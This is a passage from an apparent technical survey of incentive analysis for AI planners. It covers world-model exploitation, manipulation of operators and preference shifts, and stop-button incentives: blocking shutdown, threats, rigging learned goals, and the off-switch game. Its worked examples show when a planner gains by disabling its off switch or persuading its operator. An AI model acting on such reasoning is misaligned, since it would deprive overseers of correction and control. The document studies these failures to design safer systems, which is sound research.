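A planner that takes future changes to its model into account could prevent further training, or make sure that the cost function changes to match the retrained model. A planner that ignores time inconsistency (a TI-ignoring planner) plans as if the present model will stay in use. It has no incentive to influence the model if the cost function is fixed, the model affects the world only through the planner's actions, and the planner does not expect to learn anything from later versions of the model. But if engineers retrain the model without adapting the cost function, this planner will not resist the retraining and will then pursue the wrong goal.

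Even with a fixed model, the cost function has to interpret the beliefs correctly. If it assigns a low cost to belief states that don't correspond to success, the planner can lower its cost by getting into those states. A fixed model keeps the relationship between the world and the beliefs the same, so people could in principle learn to read the beliefs. The beliefs must also contain the relevant facts. They can in the gridworld, because the view starts out clear and a fifth fake clears it again. Training a model to predict future views therefore favors keeping track of where the real diamond is.

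Hibbard adds in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that the method needs an accurate model. Planners without one will fail in much simpler ways, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die trying to dry their hair.

### Plans that work only in the model

This simpler failure does occur in planners that, like the robot arm, compute their cost in a learned representation. The planner searches for plans whose predicted encoding is close to the goal's, and a plan can appear close either because it works or because the model mispredicts its outcome.

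Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested this by executing a planner's best plan after every round of search. In one task, the planner used DINO-WM, a world model built on a ready-made image encoder, to steer through a door in a wall. The cross-entropy method drew 300 action sequences per round. On 148 problems, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. In the failures, the model predicted that the plan would reach the goal, but in the simulator it could end on the wrong side of the wall.

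Tian and colleagues traced most of this to an error in the training data. The recorded positions changed half as much per action as the positions in the video frames. The model had learned both rates, and its error on held-out data had looked normal, but the search found plans with oversized actions that exploited the discrepancy.

A diagram of the outside world would show

plan → position → camera image → cost,

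and every part of it would be in order. The camera is clean and nobody has touched the goal image or the cost function. The test finds an instrumental control incentive on the position, as the designers intended. But the planner does not minimise the cost in this diagram. It minimises a cost computed on a prediction, so the predicted state needs a node of its own:

- plan → predicted state → predicted cost ← goal image
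- world-model weights → predicted state
- plan → real state

In the diagram, no path leads from the real state to the cost that the planner minimises, so the diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on the predicted state but not on the real one. The two states agree only because both depend on the same plan and starting point, and how well they agree depends on the model's weights. The predicted state is an input to the cost, and a search can falsify it just by choosing an unusual sequence of permitted actions.

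Replanning updates the planner on the real state, because the next search starts from a new sensor reading. When the planner on the wall task stopped each search after 10 rounds and was allowed a second plan, it solved 88% of the problems. Results from a single search are less informative about a planner that can replan than about one that has to commit to a long plan or can't undo its first mistake.

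### Errors in the prediction

In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) had found a similar gap between predicted and real distance to the goal, but only for planners that use gradient descent. The cross-entropy method showed almost no gap on 50 maze problems. Tian and colleagues explain how both results can be right. When they ran the cross-entropy method on the same kind of maze, it lost none of the 50 problems it had solved at some point in the search, but on the wall task it lost 52%. Across thirteen combinations of model, task and search method, seven lost between 14% and 68%, and the other six lost at most 8%.

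*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) followed a gradient search at 720 points in a maze that a simulated four-legged robot had to cross. The real error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps of the search and was 23.4 after 90. The gap between real and predicted error nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. The model picked the best of eight plans produced by such searches 12.0% of the time, when chance would give 12.5%. It picked the best of eight plans taken from recorded behaviour 27.0% of the time. The model can therefore compare ordinary plans to some extent and still fail on plans produced by searching against it.

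Part of the explanation is purely statistical. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, write the predicted cost of a plan as its real cost plus an error. If N plans are about equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the plan with the lowest predicted cost will look better than it is by about

σ√(2 log N).

For the 9,000 plans in a typical search, that is 4.3σ. The formula assumes a fixed set of plans, which isn't true of a search that adapts its samples, so Jia and colleagues treat it as a prediction to test. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) gives a related bound on how much a planner loses. The bound depends on the model's worst error over all actions and grows in proportion to the number of steps. A low average error on recorded data does not limit that worst error.

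Jia and colleagues also tested the planner built on V-JEPA 2 in a simulated kitchen. They measured how often the cost rates a successful plan as better than a failed one, where 0.5 is chance. The cost scored 0.97 when computed on what the camera showed afterwards, but 0.38 when computed on the model's predictions. The tasks were easy, mostly short reaching movements, and a robot that stood still would have passed 69 of the 90 evaluation tasks. But planners with other world models showed the same pattern on a harder set of simulated manipulation tasks, where the cost scored 0.94 on real outcomes and 0.54 on predictions.

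Many failures happen simply because the search misses a better solution. On a block-pushing task, Jia and colleagues found that in 29 of 34 failures, a known solution had a lower cost than everything the search had tried. Quadrupling the number of samples raised the successes from 62 to 70 out of 96. *IMWM* (2026) replaced the learned model with the true dynamics, and the planner barely improved.

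Jia and colleagues attribute most failures on the wall task to the search, because a scripted route through the door had a lower predicted cost than the plan the search chose in 19 of 25 cases. This is compatible with what Tian and colleagues saw, since the search can abandon a good plan for one the model overrates and still miss a third plan that the model would have rated even higher.

### Errors in the reading of the state

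The planner can also predict the right encoding and get a misleading cost from it. In *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared distances between encodings with distances between the physical states they represent. For LeWorldModel, the correlation was 0.13 on block pushing and 0.00 on moving a cube, compared with 0.70 and 0.46 for DINO-WM. A simple decoder could still recover most of the physical state from LeWorldModel's encodings, but that information lay in directions that contributed almost nothing to the distance, and the planner uses only the distance.

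Hu and colleagues also prove a bound that separates the two kinds of error. When a planner picks the best-looking of M plans, the squared distance of the result from the goal exceeds that of the best available plan by at most

2s_q√(M(1 − ρ)) + (2s_q/s_z)(2ZE + E²).

Here ρ is the correlation, across the plans, between the real squared distance to the goal and the squared distance between encodings, and s_q and s_z are the standard deviations of these two squared distances. Z is the largest distance between the encodings of a real outcome and the goal, and E is the largest prediction error. The first term comes from misreading the state and disappears if ρ = 1. The second comes from wrong predictions and disappears if E = 0. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) reports correlations of only 0.30 to 0.61 between the goal cost in V-JEPA 2.1, a later version, and a robot arm's distance from its goal. Its own model,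 which represents objects separately, reached 0.67 to 0.89.

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, isolated the cost function by letting planners search in the true simulator, so that every prediction was correct. They trained the cost function on human comparisons of short clips in which a robot arm tries to open a drawer. One of the two researchers judged 300 pairs, and the resulting cost function agreed with 97% of the judgements held back for testing. The planner started from a policy that opened the drawer in 10 of 10 runs. The drawer opened in 20 of 20 runs with a gentle search but in none of 20 with a hard search, where the arm pulled at the air about 10 cm short of the handle.

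Bakshi and Bose found that a cost function trained on 500 artificial judgements had a test accuracy of 88%, but its scores correlated at only 0.07 with the true quality of the planner's own candidates. The test accuracy was misleading because a search chooses among small variations of one plan, which are much harder to rank than typical pairs of clips. On a window-opening task, by contrast, searching harder helped with every cost function they trained.

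### Repairs

These repairs are meant to keep the predicted cost close to the real cost on the plans a search will find. None of them can cut the path from the plan to the predicted state, because a planner works by using that path.

Tian and colleagues check a plan's actions against the states predicted for it. A small network estimates the total movement needed to get from one predicted state to the next, and the planner penalizes plans whose actions do not match that estimate. On the wall task, this raised success from 39% to 76%, close to the 82% of a model retrained on corrected data, and added at most 3.1% to planning time. It did not significantly help planners that rarely lost a solved problem. Filtering out suspicious plans afterwards worked badly, because the predicted future of an overrated plan looks as realistic as that of a good plan.

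Agrawal and colleagues train the world model on states and actions that they have changed slightly, in whatever way makes its predictions worst. After this training, gradient search matched or beat the cross-entropy method in a tenth of the time.

For a learned cost, Bakshi and Bose found it most effective to collect judgements on the planner's own behaviour. When half of 500 artificial judgements were on trajectories from an earlier round of planning, a hard search opened the drawer in 8 of 10 runs, compared with 11 of 20 when all the judgements were on older recordings. They also tried adjusting the strength of the search according to how well the cost function ranked 100 pairs of the planner's candidates. The drawer opened in all 50 runs when an oracle that had the true scores ranked the pairs, but in 5 of 10 when the person whose judgements had trained the cost function ranked them. That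 person's rankings cannot reveal a mistake that the person and the cost function share.

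## Incentives to influence the operator who supplies the goal

The drawer-opening robot took its cost from one person's judgements of video clips, and nothing the robot did could reach that person. A planner that talks to its operator is in a different position. The operator's words, ratings and preferences determine the cost, and the planner's actions can change all of them:

action → operator → goal → cost.

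Guarding the file that holds the cost parameters does not close this path, because the operator has permission to change the file.

### Posts, opinions and clicks

In the recommender that Everitt and colleagues analyse, a reader takes the operator's place. The reader's clicks set the cost, with each click worth one point (a cost of −1). The diagram has these arrows:

- original opinions → model of the reader → posts
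- original opinions → influenced opinions ← posts
- influenced opinions → clicks ← posts

The diagram admits value of control for the original opinions, since some readers are easier to serve than others, but no path leads from the posts to those opinions. It admits an instrumental control incentive on only two variables, the influenced opinions and the clicks. For example, a more emotional reader may be easier to predict, so posts that provoke strong feelings could increase later clicks.

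Their redesign scores the recommender on the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the reader's original opinions:

posts → predicted clicks ← model of the reader.

The recommender still has an incentive to increase the predicted clicks, so it still looks for posts the reader will like. These posts still change the reader's opinions, but the recommender no longer gains from those changes as long as the click predictor does not reflect them. It also keeps serving the reader's original opinions even if the reader has since changed them for good reasons.

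### Asking or persuading

Unlike the recommender, a planner that can talk can choose between finding out what its operator wants and changing what the operator says. Suppose the operator wants either an easy job or a hard one done, and the planner considers them equally likely. Doing the job the operator means earns 12 points if it is the easy one and 10 if it is the hard one. Doing the wrong job earns nothing. The planner can ask the operator, who will answer truthfully, or talk the operator into naming the easy job. Either action subtracts 1 point.

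| The cost depends on | Asking | Persuading |
|---|---|---|
| the stated goal | ½ × 12 + ½ × 10 − 1 = 10 | 12 − 1 = 11 |
| the intended goal | ½ × 12 + ½ × 10 − 1 = 10 | ½ × 12 − 1 = 5 |

If the stated goal determines the cost, the planner persuades the operator to ask for the easy job, and half the time the operator ends up with the wrong one. Persuasion gains the planner only one point, and it would gain nothing if both jobs were worth the same. If the intended goal determines the cost, persuasion leaves the planner worse off, because it does the easy job without knowing whether the operator wanted it.

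The planner never observes the intended goal. Its designers have to connect the cost to something in the operator's mind, and they can try to do this in several ways.

### Learning the intended goal directly

In direct learning, the planner treats the intended goal θ\* as an unknown fact and works like this:

1. The designers list the possible goals and give each a prior probability.
2. They write down a model of the operator, which specifies how likely each remark or action would be under each goal.
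3. The planner observes what the operator says and does, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule.
4. It picks the plan with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the goals that are still possible, and takes into account what it expects to learn on the way.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same payoff and the goal, known only to the human, stays fixed. The human therefore has a reason to teach and the robot to learn, although nobody programs either aim. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to solve such games with much less computation. In the larger problems they could then solve, the human behaved like a teacher, and the robot interpreted the behaviour as teaching.

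In the diagram, D_2 stands for the data the operator provides:

- A_1 → D_2 → A_2 → S_3 → C_3
- D_2 ← θ\* → C_3

The planner has no instrumental control incentive on the intended goal θ\*, because no arrow leads into it. It can have one on the data, because its first action affects what the operator says, which affects its second action. Everitt and colleagues argue that the only such incentive is to make the data more informative about θ\*. Their argument uses the same three assumptions they made about cost parameters (private, uninformative and state-based). An operator who enjoys being consulted would violate the state-based assumption, because the cost would depend directly on the data.

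In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, a direct learner that trusts the operator goes to the operator as soon as it can, learns that diamonds are wanted, and collects them. The TI-ignoring planner passed the operator only because the operator stood on the quickest route. If the gridworld also contained an unreliable source of instructions, the direct learner would ignore that source.

An incentive to extract information is mostly welcome, but it has no built-in limit. In the example with two jobs, starting the easy job without asking is worth 6 points, and knowing the operator's wishes without losing any points would be worth 11, so the planner would give up as many as 5 points to learn them. Suppose a polite question gets the right answer only 80% of the time because the operator is distracted, and cornering the operator until the answer is certain loses 2 points. The polite question is worth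 0.8 × 11 − 1 = 7.8 points and the interrogation is worth 11 − 2 = 9, so the planner interrogates the operator unless its objective also deducts more than 1.2 points for the operator's distress. Everitt and colleagues mention forceful interrogation as a case their result does not exclude.

A wrong model of the operator does more damage. Suppose that a leading question loses the planner only half a point and always gets the answer "easy", but the designers' model treats every answer as truthful, however the question is phrased. The planner then expects 11 − 0.5 = 10.5 points from the leading question and 10 from the neutral one. It asks the leading question, hears "easy", becomes certain that the easy job is the goal and does it, which in reality brings an average of ½ × 12 − 0.5 = 5.5 points. The planner persuades the operator without aiming to deceive anyone. More experience won't correct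 the model, because the planner never observes the intended goal or the points it really loses, so it can't check the answers. Everitt and colleagues therefore say that the designers must specify the model of the operator themselves.

Following the 2016 game, one could derive that model by assuming that people act roughly rationally, choosing better actions more often than worse ones. An operator whom the planner has misled may not behave this way. Malik and colleagues' method allows other assumptions about the human, but someone still has to choose them.

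The planner's prior can also keep it from learning which job the operator wants. A planner that starts out more than 90% sure of the easy job will not give up a point to ask, and one that gives the hard job zero probability will keep it at zero whatever the operator says. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes cases in which errors in the programmed set of goals remove the reason to obey a shutdown command. It argues for systems whose obedience depends on fewer things being correct, such as one small module that engineers have verified.

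### The goal the operator would have given

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates another approach with a goal written in an envelope. If the planner is told to pursue the goal that somebody wrote there an hour ago, it cannot affect that goal. If it is told to pursue whatever goal the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own. But it could also be told to pursue the goal that people would have written by then if they had never switched the planner on. The planner can still put its own note in the envelope, but it gains nothing by doing so, because the note is no evidence of what people would otherwise have written.

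Everitt and colleagues turn this into a procedure:

1. The designers choose a fixed safe policy that should have very little influence on the operator. In the gridworld, the policy is to walk to the operator and stay there.
2. The planner learns from experience how the operator sets the cost parameters in different circumstances.
3. It predicts the parameters θ̃_t that would be in force at each time if the safe policy had chosen all its actions.
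4. It minimises Σ C(S_t; θ̃_t), where the states S_t are the ones its real plan would lead to.

The diagram contains two copies of the world, one in which the planner acts and one in which the safe policy does. The cost takes its states from the first copy and its parameters from the second. Since no arrow leads from the planner's actions to the second copy, there is no instrumental control incentive on θ̃. (Decoupled approval, which collects feedback on actions that the system chooses separately from the ones it takes, has a similar purpose.)

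Suppose the safe policy in the two-job example is to ask a neutral question and wait. Persuading the operator is then worth 5 points, as with direct learning, because persuasion doesn't change how the operator would have answered the neutral question. Asking is worth 10. If the planner could predict the answer from old records, it would skip the question and get 11. The planner still has an incentive to find out what the operator would have said, which can lead to the same intrusive behaviour as before.

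This design requires a prediction of what the operator would have done, rather than a hand-written model of how words relate to intentions. The planner can learn to make this prediction from data as long as the operator reacts by the same stable rules in both copies of the world. If the prediction is wrong, the planner pursues the wrong goal and may treat the operator's protests as irrelevant.

The planner may ignore a correction even when the prediction is right. Suppose the planner floods the cellar while cleaning it, and the operator tells it to stop cleaning cellars. Under the safe policy, it would have stood next to the operator, the cellar would not have flooded, and the operator would never have given that order. The cost function uses the parameters from that hypothetical case, so it leaves out the correction. It excludes all of the planner's influence on the operator, including the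 influence the planner has by showing the operator its mistakes.

### What uninfluenceable learning rules out

Armstrong and colleagues give general definitions that cover these designs. A process for learning a goal is riggable if the planner can, by acting differently, change the goal it expects to end up with. Persuasion in the two-job example does this, because it raises the probability of the easy goal from one half to one. The process is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the environment that the planner can't control, so learning the goal means discovering those facts.

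An uninfluenceable process is never riggable, but an unriggable process can still be open to manipulation. Suppose a coin toss assigns a chess program both a side to play and a goal, which is normally for that side to win. Before the toss, the program can arrange for the goal to be reversed, so that its goal will be for its opponent to win. The probability that the goal is a White win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the program does best by reversing the goal, since losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

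Armstrong and colleagues tested the difference in a small gridworld where a robot asks its parents which career to pursue. Money lies one square north of the robot and is worth 10 points to a banker. A stethoscope lies one square south and is worth 1 point to a doctor. The father is one square west and the mother two squares east, and the robot loses 0.1 points with every move. The standard learner averages the two goals until it visits a parent, then adopts the goal that parent names. The counterfactual learner uses the goal that the mother would name, because its safe policy is to walk straight to her. Armstrong and colleagues treat that goal as the correct one.

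| What the robot knows about the answers | What the standard learner does | Its points by its own goal | Its points by the correct goal | Counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Visits the father and does what he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
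| The parents agree, on either career | Visits the father and does what he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When both parents would say doctor, the standard learner avoids asking. Without an answer it can count half of the banker's 10 points, whereas an answer would leave it with a goal worth 1 point. When the mother would say banker, the learner makes a trip to hear an answer it already knows, and loses 0.4 points whichever career is used to score it. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process leads to similar waste after a suitable relabelling of its goals. The policy that looks best is then certain to do worse than some other policy, by every goal the process could produce.

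An uninfluenceable learning process can still learn a goal that isn't sensible. The same paper proves that any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that leads to the same optimal behaviour, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. The chess program's counterpart would therefore also pursue odd mixtures of the two goals and lose on purpose.

In practice, people want to correct a planner while it runs. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process humans can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers of an uninfluenceable one must get a great deal right in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Everitt and colleagues propose a compromise in which the planner learns its goal by one of the uninfluenceable methods but plans as if that method will never change. It then has no incentive to resist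 if the operator replaces the method with a simpler one. The operator can therefore still intervene if the original model turns out to be wrong, which seems to me the most likely outcome in any real project.

### Holtman's input terminal

With Holtman's input terminal, people type in the cost function, so the planner does not have to infer a goal from their behaviour. They can start with a rough version and correct it later. In Holtman's example, the owners want to make people happy and begin with a function that counts smiles. When the planner finds a drug that makes people smile, the owners type in a new function that leaves out anyone who has taken it.

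Holtman first shows an unsafe version. Let I_t be the function on the terminal at time t and X_t the rest of the world. In the planning world, each step gets its cost from the function on the terminal at that step:

C_t = I_t(X_t, X_{t+1}).

Suppose the function gives one point per new paperclip. The planner can make 10 paperclips in this step and at most 10 in the next, or it can spend this step typing in a function that gives 10^10000 points for anything. It types in the new function, and it would try to do so even if it had to fight its owners for the terminal with only a 1% chance of winning.

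The safer version changes two sets of arrows in the planning world:

1. The present function, I_0, determines the cost at every step, so the arrows from later signals to the costs disappear.
2. The arrows from later signals to the planner's later actions disappear too.

Typing in the huge function now earns no points in the next step and loses the 10 points from this one, so the planner makes paperclips. In the real world, it still reads the terminal before each round of planning and adopts whatever function it finds there.

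This is the TI-ignoring planner again, with the operator's typed function as its cost parameters. It has no incentive to extract information. If the terminal is set to the easy job, the planner does that job without giving up a point to ask a question. This scores 6 points on average under the intended goal, unless the operator types in a correction in time. The planner uses no model of the operator's intentions, so a wrong model cannot mislead it, but it follows the typed function exactly even if the function is badly written.

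The planner may still want to influence the operator for other reasons. People can help or hinder paperclip production, so the path action → people → paperclips → cost remains. Holtman notes that this path could make threats worthwhile. The terminal is also a source of scrap metal, so Holtman suggests placing it far from the factory and supplying cheaper metal nearby.

Because of the missing arrows, typing a new function into the terminal has no effect in the planning world. In Holtman's earlier simulations, the simulated people in that world ended up physically attacking the planner. A planner that predicts such an attack may prepare for it, although its real operators have a working terminal and no reason to attack.

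### Preferences that change in any case

People's preferences change no matter what a planner does. But direct learning assumes that the operator has one fixed goal, and the counterfactual design assumes that the safe policy leaves the operator's wishes roughly unchanged.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated readers whose tastes lie on a circle and start out close together. In two regions of the circle, readers choose less randomly, which lets a recommender get more engagement from them. A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove most readers into one region and scored 7.49, while one that optimized only for the next choice scored 5.71. Measured by the readers' initial tastes, the long-term recommender scored −0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99. The short-sighted recommender also moved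 readers in that direction, but less far.

To estimate how tastes would have changed without such pressure, the researchers ideally wanted data from readers who could see everything on offer and choose freely. No such data exist, so they used a recommender that picks at random. Tastes drifted under the random recommender too, towards the opposite side of the circle, which shows that "no influence" and "no change" are different baselines. The simulation can't show how often real recommenders influence tastes, because the researchers built it so that a long-term recommender would gain from doing so.

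In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) define an objective as giving an incentive to influence a person if every optimal policy makes that person's preferences develop differently than they would if the system did nothing. Like Carey's impact incentive, this definition includes side effects.

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially values each showing at −100 points and being left alone at 10. Once converted, he values a showing at 100 and being left alone at −100. If Bob's preferences at each moment determine the score, showing him conspiracy theories at each of three steps brings −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 points, while leaving him alone brings 30. Over two steps, showing him the theories brings 0 points and leaving him alone brings 20. A shorter planning horizon would therefore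 protect Bob, but it would make clickbait more attractive, because the reader's loss of trust comes later.

Using a person's starting preferences also protects ordinary Bob. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one, and will convert him again if he recovers. Regularly asking him for new instructions does not help, because converted Bob asks for more of the same. Starting preferences can even give the system a reason to change a person. Derek, for example, wants to be a poet, and a system that serves this wish will push him into a life he then dislikes.

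An objective based on the preferences people would have developed on their own comes closest to the counterfactual design. It avoids locking anyone in, but it doesn't reward the system for helping people improve on what they would have become without it, and it doesn't protect Derek. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be useful. The most cautious one accepts a policy only if every version of the person that the system could bring about rates it at least as highly as doing nothing, and in Bob's case only doing nothing meets that test.

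It also isn't always clear what doing nothing means, since a recommender, for example, has to show something. For their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues use ordinary news as the default and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same numbers and transitions as Bob's. Diana is tired and lying on the couch, and a digital trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but is glad of them once she has energy. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no rule based only on the mathematical structure can recommend both. They accept that modeling whatever makes the two cases different would help in principle, but doubt that designers could get all the relevant information out of people and into the model.

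## Incentives over the stop button

An operator who can't correct a planner's goal in time may still be able to switch the planner off. Designers want the planner to have a response incentive, meaning that every optimal plan reacts to the stop command. They don't want it to have an instrumental control incentive, which would exist if the planner could gain by influencing whether the command comes.

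### One command, two incentives

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, draw the situation with two decisions by the system:

D_1 → H → D_2 → S → C

D_1 stands for everything the planner does before the operator decides, H for the operator's request to stop, and D_2 for the planner's reaction. S is whether the planner has shut down, along with any helper systems it has built. (The last node in their version is the operator's utility. Putting the planner's own cost there shows the planner's incentives.)

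The response incentive concerns the arrow H → D_2, and the instrumental control incentive concerns the whole path from D_1 through H to C. Designers want the planner to obey stop requests, but obeying them completes the path that gives it an incentive to prevent them. This is because a planner that obeys a request loses the rest of its work, whereas one that ignores requests loses nothing when one arrives and so has no reason to prevent it.

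Drawing the arrow H → D_2 doesn't make the planner obey. Suppose the cost counts only finished work, and a request carries no news about how the work will go. The request is then a nonrequisite observation, the test deletes its link, and there is no response incentive. Designers can get a reaction in three ways:

- The cost can depend on the request itself: H → C.
- The cost can depend on the operator's wishes, which also shape the request: H ← wishes → C.
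- The request can stop the machine whatever the planner decides: H → S.

### Ten steps and a button

Suppose a planner has ten steps and earns one point for each step of work. There is a one-half probability that the operator will press the stop button after step five. The planner can block the button at the start, which uses one step.

| What the planning model contains | Leaving the button alone | Blocking it |
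|---|---|---|
| The button stops the planner | ½ × 10 + ½ × 5 = 7.5 | 9 |
| The button has no effect | 10 | 9 |
| The button doesn't stop the planner, but an operator who presses it also removes the materials | ½ × 10 + ½ × 5 = 7.5 | 9 |

With the button in its planning model, the planner blocks it. If the probability of a press is q, leaving the button alone earns 10 − 5q, so blocking wins whenever q is above 0.2. Without the button's effect, blocking only wastes a step. In the last row the planner blocks the button again, because the model still contains one of the two paths from blocking to the cost:

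- block → press → planner stops → work → cost
- block → press → materials → work → cost

### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong study systems that learn while people keep stopping them. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so the robot earns nothing. Fetching boxes therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody meant to change its task.

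Their remedy is to treat the interruption as part of the robot instead of part of its surroundings. When someone presses the button, a separate interruption policy chooses the robot's actions for a while, and the learning algorithm treats those actions as if the robot had chosen them. They call a system safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, its own policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Interruptions must sometimes fail to take effect at first, because otherwise they could keep the system from exploring, but the chance that they take effect can rise towards 1.

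A second example shows what goes wrong without this property. One action earns 0.9 per step and never leads to an interruption. Another earns 1 per step but leads to a state where an interruption can force the system into an action that earns nothing. If each future step counts half as much as the one before, the first action is worth 1.8 and the second is worth 2 without interruptions. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, the second is worth at most 1.75, so a system that takes them into account chooses the first.

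Q-learning is safely interruptible, but Sarsa is not, because Sarsa learns from the next action taken, which an interruption may have forced. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by having Sarsa learn instead from an action drawn from its own policy. They also prove a weaker version of safe interruptibility for an idealised system that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate.

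A model-based planner could copy the method by storing forced actions as ordinary data. Its world model would then learn the effects of standing still, but not that an operator may later force the planner to stand still. The method is less suitable for stops that the planner should prepare for. If someone switches a robot off at two every night, for example, the robot should first put down whatever it is carrying. Orseau and Armstrong suspect that such scheduled interruptions need a completely different solution.

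### Holtman's interlocks

Holtman leaves the stop out of the planning world directly. The real machine has a mode, "go" or "stop". In "go" it carries out the planner's chosen action, and in "stop" it does nothing, or follows a shutdown routine that people have prepared. Any of three interlocks switches it permanently to "stop":

1. Someone presses the button.
2. The machine has run for longer than a set time, in case the people overseeing it can no longer act.
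3. The planner's predicted total score rises above a set limit, which suggests that it has become much more powerful than its designers expected.

The planning world has no modes, so the simulated planner keeps working after the button is pressed, as the second row of the table shows. The design doesn't need a response incentive either, because the stop takes effect without any decision by the planner.

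The third row is what Holtman calls an indirect incentive. In Holtman's example, a paperclip planner considers threatening to kill people unless they help it. People who believe they can stop the planner are less likely to give in, so the threat works better if the planner blocks the button first. The path to the cost goes through people's behaviour, and it remains even though the button itself has no effect in the model.

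In the ten-step example, the operators could change their habits and remove the materials after only a fraction r of presses. The planner then earns 10 − 2.5r by leaving the button alone, so it blocks the button only if r is above 0.4. But the designers would have to anticipate every such reaction. The planner's model may also be inaccurate here, because its records contain no case of a person pressing the button and seeing the machine continue.

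Holtman notes that the incentive to block disappears if the planner predicts that people would always reach the button first. A coercive plan's predicted score might also be high enough to trip the score limit before the machine acts. If the score stays under the limit, however, the machine may carry out the plan.

The planner also has no incentive to put interlocks on a helper system it builds, because they would lower the predicted score. The score limit counts the helper's contribution, but if the limit is triggered after the helper has started, it stops only the original machine. Holtman describes the general problem of stopping such helpers as unsolved.

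### A reason to defer

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, try to give the system a positive reason to leave the switch alone. A robot has a plan whose value to a person, V, it doesn't know for certain. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the switch, or switch itself off, for a value of 0. It can also announce the plan and wait, and the person then either allows it or switches the robot off. The robot's payoff is the person's payoff. If the person allows a plan of value V with probability π(V), the robot's gain from waiting is

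Δ = E[π(V)V] − max(E[V], 0).

Suppose the plan is equally likely to be worth 6 points or −4. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. A person who knows the plan's value and chooses rationally will allow the plan only if it is good, so waiting is worth ½ × 6 = 3, and Δ = 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational person Δ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The proof resembles the standard result that free information never hurts a decision-maker.

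The diagram for this game needs the arrows H ← wishes → C. Without the arrow from the wishes to the request, the chance of being switched off doesn't depend on whether the plan is good. Waiting is then worth p × E[V] for some fixed probability p, which is never more than the value of the better option, acting or switching off. This is the case for a planner that models its operator as an ordinary part of the environment that presses the button at random.

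The gain also depends on how well the person chooses. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 3 − 5e, which beats acting as long as e is below 0.4. If the robot becomes 90% sure that the plan is good, acting is worth 5 and waiting is worth 5.4 − 5.8e, so waiting is better only if e is below about 0.07. A robot that is certain of the plan's value will wait only for a person who never errs. Acting without waiting is sometimes right, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But it is dangerous if the robot is confident and wrong, and a planner that keeps learning about its operator will tend to grow more confident.

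These results partly rely on a bell-shaped belief about V and a particular formula for human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops both assumptions and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics of its beliefs and the person's errors.

### When a person is in control

The lack of an incentive to touch the button doesn't mean that the operator can use it well. Carey and Everitt therefore define control by what happens, without reference to what the system is trying to do. Let B be the benefit to the operator, with 0 as a neutral level. They call a system shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

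- **Obedience:** P(S = off | do(H = stop)) = 1. If anyone sets the request to "stop", the system shuts down.
- **Vigilance:** the operator requests a stop whenever, on the information the operator has, the expected B is lower with the system going on than with it shut down.
- **Caution:** E[B_{S = off}] ≥ 0. The expected benefit would not be negative if the system shut down.

An obedient, cautious system with a vigilant operator has a non-negative expected benefit. When continuing would be worse than stopping, the operator asks the system to stop and it complies, so it continues only when that is at least as good as stopping. Its expected benefit is therefore at least that of shutting down, which caution ensures is non-negative. Without caution, a system could escape shutdown by making itself indispensable, for instance by arranging for a disaster to follow if anyone switched it off.

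Vigilance depends on the operator as much as on the system. It rules out deception to avoid a stop that the operator should request, but allows other kinds of manipulation. Carey and Everitt give the example of a system that cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant operator may let it continue because the cure outweighs the manipulation.

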